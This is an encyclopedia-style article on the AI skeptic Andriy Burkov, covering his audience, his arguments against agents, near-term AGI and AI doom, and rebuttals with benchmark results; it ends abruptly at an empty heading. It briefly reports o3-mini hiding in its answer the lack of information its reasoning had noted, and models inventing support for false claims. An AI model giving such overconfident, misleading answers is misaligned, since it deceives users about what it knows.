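# Andriy Burkov's online influence and the responses to Burkov's AI skepticism

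## Burkov's audience and way of posting

Andriy Burkov is a machine learning author and practitioner in Quebec City whose LinkedIn newsletter had nearly 900,000 subscribers in early 2025. He tells his audience that large language models are useful, that companies exaggerate what AI agents can do and how near AGI is, and that fears of an AI apocalypse are misplaced. That puts him at odds both with people who expect the technology to keep improving quickly and with people who think it could end in catastrophe, though these two groups often disagree with each other.

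A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large text collections to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. An AI agent is an LLM that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A hallucination is a false statement in a model's output that reads as fact. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. Existential risk from AI, informally called "AI doom", is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe.

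### Career and books

Burkov holds a doctorate in computer science from Université Laval in Quebec. His dissertation, from around 2010, dealt with multi-agent decision-making and predates LLM-based agents by years. The fullest account of his career is SuperDataScience's *LLMs and Agents Are Overhyped, with Dr. Andriy Burkov* (2025), a podcast interview with host Jon Krohn. In it, Burkov traced his interest in text to the first programs he wrote after getting online in 1998, which checked gaming websites and emailed him when a new article appeared.

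His later work was similar but on a much larger scale. Besides a spell at Fujitsu, Burkov joined WANTED Analytics, a Quebec City firm of about 30 people that collected job advertisements. The consultancy CEB bought the firm, Gartner bought CEB, and Gartner later sold the business as TalentNeuron, so Burkov said he "changed four companies without changing my chair". Some 35,000 to 40,000 software robots download job postings, and for most of those years Burkov's team interpreted the text. Its programs had to recognize that "JS" and "JavaScript" are the same skill, and that "excel in Word" refers to Microsoft Word but not Excel. Although Burkov is skeptical of LLMs, he has relied on language models at work for years. His team adopted them early, around 2018 or 2019, starting with Google's BERT, which can classify text but cannot write it. To extract salaries, the team once had to label examples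 by hand in each of about 25 languages. It can now reuse the labels from one language for another, which Burkov told Krohn he would have called crazy ten years earlier.

It is unclear whether Burkov still works at TalentNeuron. Krohn introduced him as its machine learning lead in March 2025, but the training company DataCamp listed it as a former job a month later. His author page on Leanpub, a self-publishing store, still listed the job as current in June 2026, but such biographies often go years without an update.

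Burkov has written three books. *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book* (2019) established his reputation. *Machine Learning Engineering*, a Covid-era project, covers the use of machine learning on business problems, and *The Hundred-Page Language Models Book* came out in early 2025. The third book starts decades before ChatGPT, with programs that only count words. In Burkov's example, such a program writes "horse" after "she rides a" because that phrase comes before "horse" 100 times in a collection of text and before "car" only 70 times. The method fails on long passages because the number of possible word sequences grows too fast to count. The book then builds up to the neural networks that replaced it.

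### How large the audience is

Most of the available figures come from Favikon, a company that ranks social media creators for brands and so has a reason to make creators look valuable. Its profile, *Who is Andriy Burkov?* (Boissinot, 2025), gives counts for LinkedIn, X and Burkov's LinkedIn newsletter, "Artificial Intelligence". The newsletter count is consistent with the one Burkov gave prospective advertisers that spring in *Artificial Intelligence #272*. For Burkov's smaller Substack newsletter, the newsletter directory Reletter gives only a rough number of paying readers in its entry, *True Positive Weekly*.

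| Channel | Audience | Output | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile | 461,100 followers | 65 posts a month | May 2025 | Boissinot |
| X | 43,200 followers | about 59 posts a week | May 2025 | Boissinot |
| "Artificial Intelligence" (LinkedIn) | nearly 900,000 subscribers | | March 2025 | SuperDataScience |
| "Artificial Intelligence" (LinkedIn) | more than 850,000 subscribers | | spring 2025 | Burkov |
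| "Artificial Intelligence" (LinkedIn) | more than 874,000 subscribers | | May 2025 | Boissinot |
| True Positive Weekly (Substack) | hundreds of paying subscribers | weekly | June 2026 | Reletter |

The rows overlap because one person can follow Burkov on several platforms, so their sum doesn't measure Burkov's total audience. The follower counts are also out of date. In May 2025 Favikon put growth at 0.93% on LinkedIn and 4.93% a month on X.

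Favikon also reports an engagement rate, the average number of interactions per post divided by the number of followers. The rate is 0.11% on LinkedIn (517 / 461,100) and 0.68% on X (294 / 43,200). Burkov also posts far more often on X. Multiplying the average interactions per post by the number of posts gives roughly 75,000 interactions a month on X, more than twice the 34,000 on LinkedIn, even though Burkov has less than a tenth as many followers on X.

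None of these figures measures how many people read Burkov's posts, because people can read without clicking anything, followers miss most of what an account posts, and people who don't follow the account can respond too. Subscribing also doesn't show trust, so the subscriber count doesn't support Boissinot's conclusion that Burkov has "the trust of over 800K professionals."

### The two newsletters

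The biggest number in the table, 900,000, is for Burkov's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence*, a digest of links mostly to other people's work. Issue #272 listed software that speeds up data analysis on graphics chips, a "periodic table of machine learning" and a method for training LLMs to use search engines. Issue #271 included a Google model for talking to dolphins, a "breakthrough" against attacks that smuggle instructions into a model's input, and a study measuring how long a task AI can complete. Some items are skeptical, and one issue from the turn of 2024–25 asked whether the industry was on the cusp of a slowdown. But a subscriber who reads only the newsletter gets a fairly ordinary survey of the field, so the 900,000 figure is weak evidence of how many people see Burkov's skeptical arguments.

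The issues also show why Favikon's written descriptions deserve less weight than its counts. Boissinot describes editions built around a single topic, with no sponsor in headline space, but issue #272 covers at least six topics and names its sponsors, Postman and Amazon Web Services, directly after the opening list.

The newsletter gets little response for its size. Reletter's *Artificial Intelligence* shows two unlabelled numbers beside each issue, apparently reactions and comments. Issue #256 appears twice, with 151 and 11 and with 121 and 7, which suggests that Burkov sent the same digest twice. Two issues announcing free online chapters of the language models book drew more reactions, 233 and 327, but even the higher figure is under 0.04% of the newsletter's 850,000 subscribers.

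True Positive Weekly is a separate series with the same format as the LinkedIn newsletter, including the greeting "Hey, in this issue". It had reached #165 by June 2026, whereas the LinkedIn newsletter was already at #275 in May 2025. Reletter shows one to three responses per issue. The paying readership is tiny compared with the LinkedIn list, though the Substack figure excludes free readers. By spring 2026 its links included guides to choosing an agent design and to how agents manage other agents, despite Burkov's doubts about agents.

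Boissinot names researchers, engineers and policy analysts as Burkov's readers, but doesn't say how Favikon knows this. The few people whose comments are visible under issues #271 and #272 gave occupations including LLM engineer, data analytics trainer, technology executive and community college student, and one of them was advertising a LinkedIn group. The sponsors are a better clue because they have money at stake. MongoDB paid to reach "developers building with LLMs", and Postman paid to sell places at a workshop on building agent workflows. Both companies evidently took the audience to be people who build software or want to learn how.

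### What the posts are like

Burkov's opinions are easier to find in his posts, and two from April 2025 spread most widely. Meta had just released Llama 4, a family of downloadable LLMs. In a 38-word post on X, Burkov wrote that even 30 trillion training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from) and 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) did not make it better than smaller "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. He concluded, "Model and data size scaling are over."

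The second is longer, at about 120 words in the passage that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 6. Burkov argues that GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and Llama 4 both disappointed, so making models larger no longer helps unless they are also trained to reason. That training rewards good results, so it needs tasks where a result can earn a reward: mathematics, logic, code and, more recently, factual questions that a model answers by running searches. He concludes that a business outside those fields has less to fear from general-purpose models, and he ends with the advice that "now is the time to start building your business-specific dataset". He states all of this flatly, except for a "likely" about how companies trained their search models.

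FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad*, a machine learning blog post that used one of Burkov's X posts as an illustration, gives reasons to think Llama 4 was a fair target. An experimental version had come second on LM Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. The site then said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version to please voters. The ordinary version finished just ahead of GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and on a coding test it only matched an older model less than a tenth its size. But the blog post also undercuts Burkov's numbers. The Llama 4 models that people could use had 109 billion and 400 billion parameters. The one with 2 trillion, Behemoth, was not out yet, so nobody outside Meta could test whether that much size had failed to help. One company's bad release is also weak evidence for a general law about scaling. Burkov's shorter post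 is quotable because it is so brief, but it leaves out both problems.

Simon Willison, a software developer who collects notable remarks about LLMs on a blog, quoted the passage without comment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is an LLM skeptic (someone who thinks LLMs are much less capable, or much further from AGI, than their promoters say). In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, Marcus (2025) put Burkov's verdict first in a list of confirmations of a forecast Marcus had made three years earlier. This shows that Burkov reaches skeptics, but Burkov's post contained no new data, so it could not confirm much. All three outlets that picked up the posts are specialist blogs or newsletters rather than general press.

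Boissinot says that most of Burkov's X posts refer to papers, code or statements by industry figures. The two Llama 4 texts cite no papers and rest on product releases. The line Boissinot chose to represent Burkov, "AGI today is no nearer to us than it was two years ago", is short, absolute and easy to repeat, like the scaling verdict. Burkov's tone turns cheerful when he writes about his own work. Around the start of 2025, he announced a chapter on LLMs and promised readers "not one, not two, not three, but six" programming notebooks.

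### Money and the charge of attention-seeking

Burkov sells books and a course to this audience. He owns True Positive, which publishes his books. On Leanpub, his first book has a minimum price of $20 and a suggested price of $40, and the store also sells his language models course in *AI Masterclass*, a bundle of three courses. Issues of his LinkedIn newsletter have invited companies to buy sponsorship, with the subscriber count just above the offer. Favikon estimates that one of Burkov's posts would be worth $4,200 to $5,200 to a brand, but this doesn't show that he has sold any.

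Burkov's books and AI skepticism also tend to get publicity together. Krohn's episode, with a title calling LLMs and agents overhyped, came out within weeks of the third book, and Krohn gave away five copies. In July, the podcast of Leanpub, which sells Burkov's work, released *Andriy Burkov, Author of The Hundred-Page Language Models Book & Course* (2025), which covered both the book and his reasons for thinking AGI hype premature.

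This invites the suspicion that criticizing AI is a way to get attention, which Livingston raises about LinkedIn influencers in general in *LinkedIn Is Ground Zero for the AI Temper Tantrum*. Livingston calls bashing AI there a "visibility ploy" because the site promotes whatever is likely to get a response. In Livingston's account, influencers supply complaints about AI, often drafted with AI, and will move to the next trend when this one fades. The essay does not mention Burkov, and its evidence that influencers don't mean what they write is mostly stylistic, such as em dashes and clipped sentences. Livingston also concedes that the anger reflects a real problem with employers who demand that staff use AI without training them.

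Some of this could apply to Burkov, since he profits from a large following and blunt verdicts get passed around, but the rest fits badly. Analytics Vidhya, introducing a podcast with Burkov during his Gartner years, already mentioned a huge LinkedIn following and daily posts about machine learning, so he built much of the audience before complaining about LLMs was a trend. The influencers Livingston describes offer no alternative, but the post that Willison quoted told businesses what to do next. Burkov's income also depends on people wanting to learn about LLMs, because a reader persuaded that the technology was worthless would have no use for the book, the course or the sponsors' agent tools.

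In the SuperDataScience interview, Burkov urged listeners to be skeptical of claims about agents from people whose companies stand to gain. By the same standard, his own sales are a reason to check what he says, as they would be for anyone in the industry, but they can't show whether he is right about agents or AGI.

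## Burkov's case against AI agents, imminent AGI and AI doom

Burkov made most of his case in two long podcast interviews, one with Jon Krohn on SuperDataScience in March 2025 and a later one with Kimberly Nevala on Pondering AI, titled *LLMs Are Useful Liars with Andriy Burkov*. In both he spoke as someone who builds software with LLMs, and he based many of his objections on failures he had encountered himself.

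### What Burkov grants

The robots that collect job postings for TalentNeuron follow a separate set of fixed rules for each website. A slight change to a site can break its robot, and a developer then has to open the script and find out why. Burkov told Krohn that his team was working on a system that writes the robots automatically. It starts from a company's home page, finds the careers section and the list of vacancies, and creates rules for extracting each job's title, location, date and description. It could fully automate at least half of the websites, and people still handled the rest.

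Such a system may need 15 kinds of decision, such as whether a link leads to the careers section or whether a phrase is a job title. Burkov's four-person team would once have had to collect data and train a separate model for each decision before seeing whether the whole idea worked, which he said might take years. Now the team can use an LLM with a written instruction for each one and have a prototype very quickly.

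Burkov doesn't consider the prototype good enough for customers, because errors accumulate. His example was a 15% error rate at each step. If the steps fail independently and all must be right, a 15-step chain succeeds about 9% of the time (0.85^15 ≈ 0.09). At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 86% of the time. So he recommends finding the weakest LLMs in the chain and replacing them with models that the team trains and tests on its own data.

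Burkov also finds LLMs useful outside his job. He told Pondering AI that he had built an application for translators in a weekend, including login and billing, because he was translating his book into French and was tired of pasting it into an LLM a few paragraphs at a time. He likes LLMs for proofreading and translation but not for writing. He thinks an LLM is the closest thing to phoning a professor for people who want to learn something but have no expert to ask. He guessed that 80% to 90% of answers to basic questions are reliable, which is often better than no answer. He thinks experts benefit most because they can spot the unreliable answers.

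### Hidden training data

LLMs are good at in-distribution problems, meaning those similar to their training data. Burkov says an LLM can become "arbitrarily wrong" on out-of-distribution problems, which are unlike that data. He compares this to a program that identifies animals in photographs. If its training set has no pictures of one species, it will always get that species wrong, even if the designers put the species on its list of possible answers.

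Whoever trains the animal program can check which pictures are missing, but a business that uses an LLM usually can't check what the model was trained on, because nearly all developers keep their training data secret, including most of those that let anyone download the model. Burkov attributes this secrecy to competition and copyright. The business can only guess what the data covers from what is likely to be online. A login page should be easy for the LLM to write because so many public programs have one, while a driver for unusual hardware should be hard because people rarely publish that kind of code.

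A better prompt doesn't solve this. In one of Burkov's examples, an LLM can easily write code to extract place names from documents, but a scientist who wants code to extract molecules that nobody else has worked on would have to explain the procedure line by line. That is ordinary programming in English instead of Python, with less certainty about what the code will do.

The failures also tend to come late. A system works when developers test it on examples they thought of themselves, but customers then use it in ways nobody anticipated, and nothing warns the company when an answer is wrong. The company also doesn't know how to fix the error. A few extra training examples might be enough, or the problem might be so far from the original data that no number of examples would help. Burkov advised managers to think twice, or even 30 times, before putting an LLM in front of their users.

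This is a good argument against trusting a demonstration, but Burkov goes too far when he says that nobody can know what an LLM is capable of without seeing its training data. A company can collect a few hundred real customer requests and measure how often the model gets them right. His own advice to find and replace the weakest LLMs depends on such measurements. The tests can't guarantee anything about requests unlike those in the sample, though, so his argument still holds for them. Publishing the training data might also help less than he implies. By his estimate, a modern training set has 15 to 20 trillion tokens, so checking whether it covers a particular business problem would take a lot of work.

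For TalentNeuron's chatbot, Burkov let an LLM interpret questions but never answer them. If someone asks for the average salary of a nurse in San Francisco, the LLM turns the question into labels for the occupation and the place. Ordinary software then looks up the number in a database and puts it into a sentence the team wrote in advance. The labels appear on screen so the user can notice a misreading. The answer can still be wrong if the database is wrong, but the LLM can't make up a salary. The method works only because the team knows in advance what kinds of question the service can answer.

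For broader uses, he favors retrieval, which means giving the model trusted documents to answer from. He guessed that this might cut hallucinations from 20% or 30% of answers to 1% or 2%. But he told Pondering AI that the model may then ignore useful knowledge from its training when the documents have a gap.

### Agents as relabeled LLMs

Before the SuperDataScience interview, Burkov emailed Krohn that AI agents "won't fly", which he later clarified meant they wouldn't work. According to Krohn's summary of the emails, Burkov argued that a single agent is only a rebranded LLM and that nobody can debug a multi-agent system, in which several agents act independently and exchange information to produce a joint result.

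Researchers used the word "agent" for decades before LLMs. Burkov pointed to the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and described an agent as something that acts in an environment, receives feedback from it and can choose the best next action for its goal. He told Pondering AI that companies now mostly take an off-the-shelf LLM and write in its standing instructions that it is an agent. The LLM will fluently state its goal if asked, but he thinks this shows only that it can rephrase text.

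An agent of this sort has the same blind spots as the LLM inside it. Burkov expects an agent to manage a daily news digest, because LLMs learned from so much web text, and he thinks it might manage a hotel reservation. But he jokingly guaranteed that if a company needed a replacement tractor part, and another supplier sold a similar part under a different description, the agent would buy a part for a BMW or a Mercedes. He was equally doubtful about using agents on a company's internal network, with its old software and outdated documents, where he said they would "break their teeth quite fast".

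The objection that agents get their goals from people is weaker than it sounds, because a chess program also gets its goal from its programmers and can still beat them. The stronger objection is that nobody has optimized an off-the-shelf LLM for the environment where it has to work, but this weakens if developers train LLMs with rewards for completing tasks in a browser or code editor. Burkov described similar training in his longer Llama 4 post, and he praised the Chinese company DeepSeek for training its R1 model this way without needing experts to grade the results.

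His point about debugging comes from his doctoral field. To find a fault in an ordinary program, a programmer pauses it at a chosen place, called a breakpoint, then runs one command at a time and watches the stored values until one goes wrong. Burkov asked Krohn to imagine doing this with one agent while 25 others keep working, because they are separate programs and pausing one doesn't pause the rest. Any software that runs as many independent processes has this problem. LLMs make it worse because a neural network contains no readable list of commands to step through.

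Krohn asked whether some other design would work. Burkov answered that the designer would need complete control over every agent, and could then set a schedule, fix the rules for exchanging messages and check the messages for anything abnormal. Developers can already do some of this with LLM agents by making them take turns and recording their messages. The record may show which agent made a mistake, but not why its LLM made it. Burkov is therefore right that the LLM itself is hard to inspect, but a system of LLM agents isn't always as hard to inspect as his example with 25 agents suggests.

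He also gave the example of doors that open only when two people turn two keys at the same time, standing too far apart for one person to turn both. They are designed this way because any one person is unreliable. Burkov thinks AI systems could use similar safeguards someday, but that today's agents are nowhere near as reliable as a person. He said that building multi-agent systems before agents reach that level is "a recipe for disaster".

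Burkov gave no numbers for this, but a hypothetical example shows that the value of a second check depends on whether the two checkers miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10). If the second checker misses half of what the first one missed, 5% of faults get through. If they have exactly the same blind spots, 10% get through and the second checker is useless. Two agents that run on the same LLM learned from the same data, so their errors will probably overlap. This supports Burkov, since even a fairly accurate agent may be a poor check on a copy of itself. It also suggests using a different model, ordinary software or a person as the second checker.

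Burkov's forecast for agents is more sweeping in some versions than in others. Krohn introduced the episode by saying that Burkov believes agents are "destined to fail", which fits the emails, but in the interview itself Burkov allowed that they would work in some very specific cases. The show notes for Pondering AI, also a host's summary, call LLMs useful, "Although maybe not as AI agents". The milder version is easier to defend, because his arguments are grounds to expect trouble with unfamiliar tasks but don't rule out success on familiar ones.

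It is unclear whether Burkov changed his mind in 2026. According to Reletter, his Substack newsletter was still linking to articles about agents that June, but this doesn't mean he agreed with them.

### Why Burkov thinks AGI is far off

When Krohn asked for a date for AGI, Burkov gave none and compared saying that we may have AGI in the future to saying that we may have teleportation. He doesn't think AGI is impossible, since evolution somehow produced human intelligence, but he said that nobody he knew of had a clear idea how to build it. The comparison is harsher than this reasoning supports, because humans show that general intelligence can exist, while there is no example of a person teleporting.

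Burkov thinks long-term planning is the most important ability AI still lacks. Crows drop nuts in front of cars to crack them, but he said most animals use tools only for immediate needs. In his example, a monkey that needs a stick to reach a banana will sleep on the stick to keep it for the next day, but will throw it away if the bananas disappear for more than three or four days. A person would keep the stick just in case, and people even try to limit global warming for generations they will never meet. Burkov calls this planning over an infinite horizon. He argues that LLMs only react to what someone asks them, and that finding out what makes humans different would bring AGI one step closer.

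Burkov didn't report any test of how far ahead an LLM can plan, so his claim is mostly a judgment about how LLMs work. An infinite horizon is also a very high standard. A machine could do most human intellectual work if it could plan months or years ahead, so a failure to plan centuries ahead wouldn't show that AGI is far away.

According to Burkov, LLMs also lack the ability to recognize the limits of their knowledge. Someone who knows little about astronomy can tell you to ask a specialist, but he says LLMs answer anyway. A few days before the interview, he asked OpenAI's o3-mini whether his new book was good. The book had only just come out, so he was sure the model had learned nothing about it. By his account, the model's intermediate reasoning, which OpenAI let users see, included statements that the book was probably new, that there was little information about it and that its author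 had a great reputation. The final answer was that experts and readers praised the book, with no warning that this was a guess.

This is one question to one model, and it partly undercuts Burkov's claim that LLMs have no mechanism for detecting gaps in their knowledge. The lack of information appeared in o3-mini's reasoning but not in its answer. That omission still misleads the user, but it may be easier to fix than an inability to detect gaps.

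Burkov doubts that the fixes tried so far address the underlying cause of hallucination. He said that some developers train models to answer questions about famous people and to reply "I don't know" when asked about obscure ones. One model told him it had never heard of Andriy Burkov, then correctly named him as the author of *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*. Other chatbots have called him a Ukrainian footballer.

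Burkov explained to Pondering AI how such mistakes start, using the example of an LLM summarizing a document about potatoes. The model writes one word at a time, choosing each at random from the likely candidates, and "tomato" might come out as likely as "potato". If it picks "tomato", the words that follow have to fit tomatoes. Burkov thinks reasoning models do better because they first write out many facts and possible versions, which make the right word more likely in the final text. But he also finds that when he corrects a false statement, these newer models often add more false statements to support it, whereas older models used to accept the correction.

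Burkov doesn't expect size alone to solve these problems. In December 2024 he claimed that gains from pretraining, the stage in which an LLM learns from its huge text collection, had peaked. He argued the same in his April 2025 posts about Llama 4. This matters for his AGI argument because planning and self-knowledge are lasting obstacles only if more training of any kind won't provide them. In the interviews, he gives reasons to think that today's models lack these abilities, but much less reason to think that future models will also lack them.

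### Executives who predict agents

Krohn pointed out that some prominent people disagreed. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called 2025 the year of AI agents, and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce had predicted that agents would take over the labor force. Burkov replied that such executives speak for companies that answer to shareholders, and will say anything legal that raises the share price. Huang has a particular reason to promote agents, because investors will conclude that everyone needs more Nvidia chips to run them.

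Krohn had listed the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among the believers in agents, but Burkov said that he respected Karpathy and that Karpathy describes what might happen without predicting that it will. On Pondering AI, Burkov said that the claims of chief executives and venture capitalists about which professions AI will replace have "no grounds at all". He was surprised that so few scientists said so publicly, and could think only of Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

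As with Burkov's own book sales, a financial motive is a reason to check a prediction but doesn't make it false. Burkov gave the example of Salesforce, which once used a logo with the word "software" crossed out to suggest that online services would replace traditional programs. The logo exaggerated a real change. Traditional software survived, as Burkov said, but he also acknowledged that there are now a lot of online services.

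### What Burkov has said about AI doom

Burkov discussed the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in Hundred Year Podcast's *AI expert Andriy Burkov explains why a robot apocalypse isn’t coming anytime soon*. The host, Adario Strange, worded the title, which doesn't rule out a later catastrophe. Strange's description mentions other experts' predictions about thinking machines and the risks to humanity, but doesn't include Burkov's answers.

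His other interviews suggest how the argument would go. In a typical robot apocalypse story, a machine pursues its own goal over a long period and outwits the people who try to stop it. Burkov thinks that LLMs have no goals of their own, can't plan far ahead and fail in unfamiliar situations, and that nobody knows how to build a machine without these limits. If he is right about all of this, such an apocalypse isn't close.

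The weakest step in Burkov's argument is the one about goals, because a machine could do harm while pursuing a goal someone gave it or by departing from its instructions. Burkov told Krohn that LLMs sometimes don't do what people want and that nobody can really explain why. He took this as a sign that they lack real agency, but it is also a reason to be careful about what they control.

Burkov's skepticism about a robot apocalypse leaves room for serious accidents with existing AI. Talking to SuperDataScience about multi-agent systems, he said that people could sleep without worrying that agents would launch nuclear missiles only if the agents were something like AGI, which people could trust as they trust another person. In this view, the danger comes from giving power to unreliable machines and AGI is part of the solution, whereas many people who worry about AI catastrophe fear more capable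 machines. Burkov added that we would have to see whether we could trust AGI, and that it might need extra safeguards like the two keys used to launch missiles.

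## What LLM optimists reply, and how agents have performed since 2025

LLM optimists think LLMs and the agents built on them already do valuable work and will keep improving quickly. Burkov doesn't appear to have publicly debated a prominent optimist, so most of the optimists' replies are general answers to claims like Burkov's.

The nearest thing to an exchange is Burkov's March 2025 interview on SuperDataScience, where Jon Krohn disagreed only mildly. Burkov said his team could fully automate half of the websites it collects from, and Krohn was sure the share would keep rising. Krohn called the case against multi-agent systems "a compelling argument". He mostly sided with Burkov on AGI, suggesting it may need separate modules modeled on parts of the brain.

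Krohn's most useful objection concerned Burkov's claim that LLMs can't tell when a question is beyond their competence. He had noticed that answers from Anthropic's Claude now often included a warning that the topic was niche and that he should double-check the answer. The warning also appeared on questions he didn't consider niche, so he thought Anthropic had tacked it on. It still shows that LLMs don't always answer with full confidence, although a warning that appears too often isn't a sign of good self-knowledge.

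### Ptacek and the programmers

In June 2025, Thomas Ptacek, a programmer at the cloud company Fly.io, made the best-known case against AI skeptics in an essay titled "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts". Willison (2025) counted 695 comments about it on the forum Hacker News within two hours. Ptacek argued that many skeptics were judging tools that serious users had already abandoned. Someone who had tried an LLM six months earlier had probably copied code to and from a chatbot. With a coding agent, the LLM writes code, other software compiles and tests it, and the LLM gets the errors back and tries again.

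The loop matters for Burkov's argument about hallucination because if an LLM invents a command, the program fails and the agent gets an error message. A made-up claim in a book review produces no such error. The loop doesn't catch code that runs but does the wrong thing. Ptacek replied that programmers have always been responsible for the code they accept, and that they already have to read messy code from human colleagues, so they can read an LLM's too.

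Ptacek also described giving GPT-4o the logs from a machine his colleagues had been complaining about for months, while he was responding to an outage at Fly.io. Within seconds, it spotted corrupted storage records. But no LLM had access to Fly.io's live systems. He limited his case to software and was inclined to believe the skeptics about art, music and writing.

Burkov would accept much of this, having built a translation app with an LLM in a weekend. Ptacek mainly argued against the belief that AI is a passing fad, which Burkov doesn't hold. They disagree about whether an LLM can be trusted with a long series of steps. Ptacek's evidence on that point was mostly testimony, including a friend's remark that colleagues who avoided AI seemed to be standing still.

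Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, an angry and often funny rebuttal by a software consultant, attacks that testimony. The consultant had spoken to more than 150 professionals in about a year, and none of those who seemed much more productive owed it to AI. One acquaintance watched an agent spend five hours failing to fix some tests. Another said an LLM had fixed the biggest performance problem in an application while making an "insane decision" about error handling. The consultant also asks why anyone should dismiss all experience more than six months old, when enthusiasts had sounded just as confident six months before.

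These are anecdotes too, but a later comment from Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher whose caution Burkov had praised, suggests the suspicion was reasonable. In February 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with some qualifications. He credited better models that could stay on track through long tasks. If Karpathy is right, Burkov described the agents of March 2025 fairly well, but his forecast that they wouldn't work held for only about nine months.

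Some reluctant programmers have also changed their minds. In *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, Avdi describes adopting the tools unwillingly and now finding them extremely effective for building and reorganizing large programs. Avdi leaves open why some organizations can't get the same benefit.

### Sanfilippo on skeptics who changed their story

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, accuses some skeptics of rewriting history. Looking back on 2025, he says certain researchers had long called LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that an LLM has no internal representation of what a prompt means or of what it is about to say. He thinks almost everybody stopped saying so in 2025. Some then said that chain of thought, the intermediate text a reasoning model writes before answering, had turned LLMs into something new. Sanfilippo calls this a lie, because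 the architecture is the same and the model still writes its chain of thought one token at a time.

Sanfilippo gives two reasons why chain of thought helps. It adds relevant information to the text the model is working from, and training with rewards teaches the model to write steps that lead to a useful answer. Burkov explained the first reason in almost the same way on Pondering AI. He never treated reasoning models as fundamentally different, so the accusation of changing his story doesn't fit him well. But he did say that a model starting an answer doesn't know where it will end, which is close to the second belief that Sanfilippo rejects. Sanfilippo mentions accumulating evidence against that belief in his post but doesn't describe any.

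Sanfilippo also points to ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a new rule from a few examples. Skeptics had treated it as a test that LLMs would fail. By the end of 2025, he writes, very large LLMs with long chains of thought were getting impressive results on its second version. He thinks LLMs might reach AGI without a fundamentally new design, but he names avoiding extinction as the main challenge in AI for the next 20 years.

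Skeptics can reasonably change their tests, though. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concedes that complaints about moving the goalposts are often fair but argues that moving them is justified. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he would expect companies to spend trillions on AI that could replace them. AI companies' revenue was then about 10,000 times too low, which he took as a sign that the models were far less capable than those workers. He argues that a model can pass an old test for AGI because the test was too easy. This defends only those skeptics who admit that their earlier tests were easier.

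### Simple mathematics and complicated behavior

Burkov has described LLMs as fairly simple mathematics at an enormous scale. Optimists can agree and still deny that this limits what LLMs can do. You can know from a network's training rule what the training rewards, but not what method the network will learn for doing it.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network as it learned such a method. They trained it on addition that wraps around after 112, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first the network memorized the training examples and did badly on new ones. After much more training, its errors on new examples suddenly fell to almost zero. The researchers looked inside the network and found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle and to add them with trigonometry.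 The operations inside the network were equally simple before and after its errors fell.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

Both experiments show that predicting the next item can produce more than memorized phrases, but they used small models in simple worlds with fixed rules, so they don't establish that an LLM understands a company's purchasing department. The finding counts against Burkov's remark that an agent restating its goal is only repeating text, because an agent could restate its goal fluently whether or not it has a useful internal model. His better arguments don't depend on this remark. In those, he predicts that LLMs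 will fail at long or unfamiliar tasks, which can be tested against later results.

### How long agents can work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon. It finds out how long skilled people need for each of many tasks, mostly in software, and then tests which tasks a model completes. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. An agent with a horizon of 27 hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

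In March 2025, the month of Burkov's interview with Krohn, the best horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. The newer figure comes from a harder set of tasks with checkable answers, so the two aren't perfectly comparable. METR estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

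This is hard to reconcile with Burkov's claim that agents "won't fly". It also weakens his argument that errors accumulate until a long chain of steps is hopeless. His arithmetic was right, but the error rate wasn't constant, and agents that run tests can correct some mistakes along the way.

His concern about reliability has held up better. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong at any point in a task, one with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to about 23 minutes. With the one-hour horizon of March 2025, the limit was about 52 seconds. That is a huge improvement, but a business that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred still can't leave such an agent to do a day's work unsupervised. Real errors aren't spread so evenly, so these figures are rough.

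The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary business because it tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. Evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same announcement gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

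Burkov's broad forecast that agents will never work in real life has failed. He also told Krohn that agents would work in "some very specific use cases", but he didn't say which ones or how many, so that claim is too vague to test. If those cases can include two-fifths of a varied set of freelance jobs, the claim means little. A client who needs every project done properly would still agree with Burkov, since the best agent falls short on almost 60% of them.

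The same results count against Burkov's claim that LLMs can't plan, at least in the everyday sense, because an agent has to put steps in a workable order to finish many hours' worth of programming. Burkov's stricter standard was planning over an infinite horizon, and no finite test could show that a machine or a person can do that.

### Problems that nobody had solved

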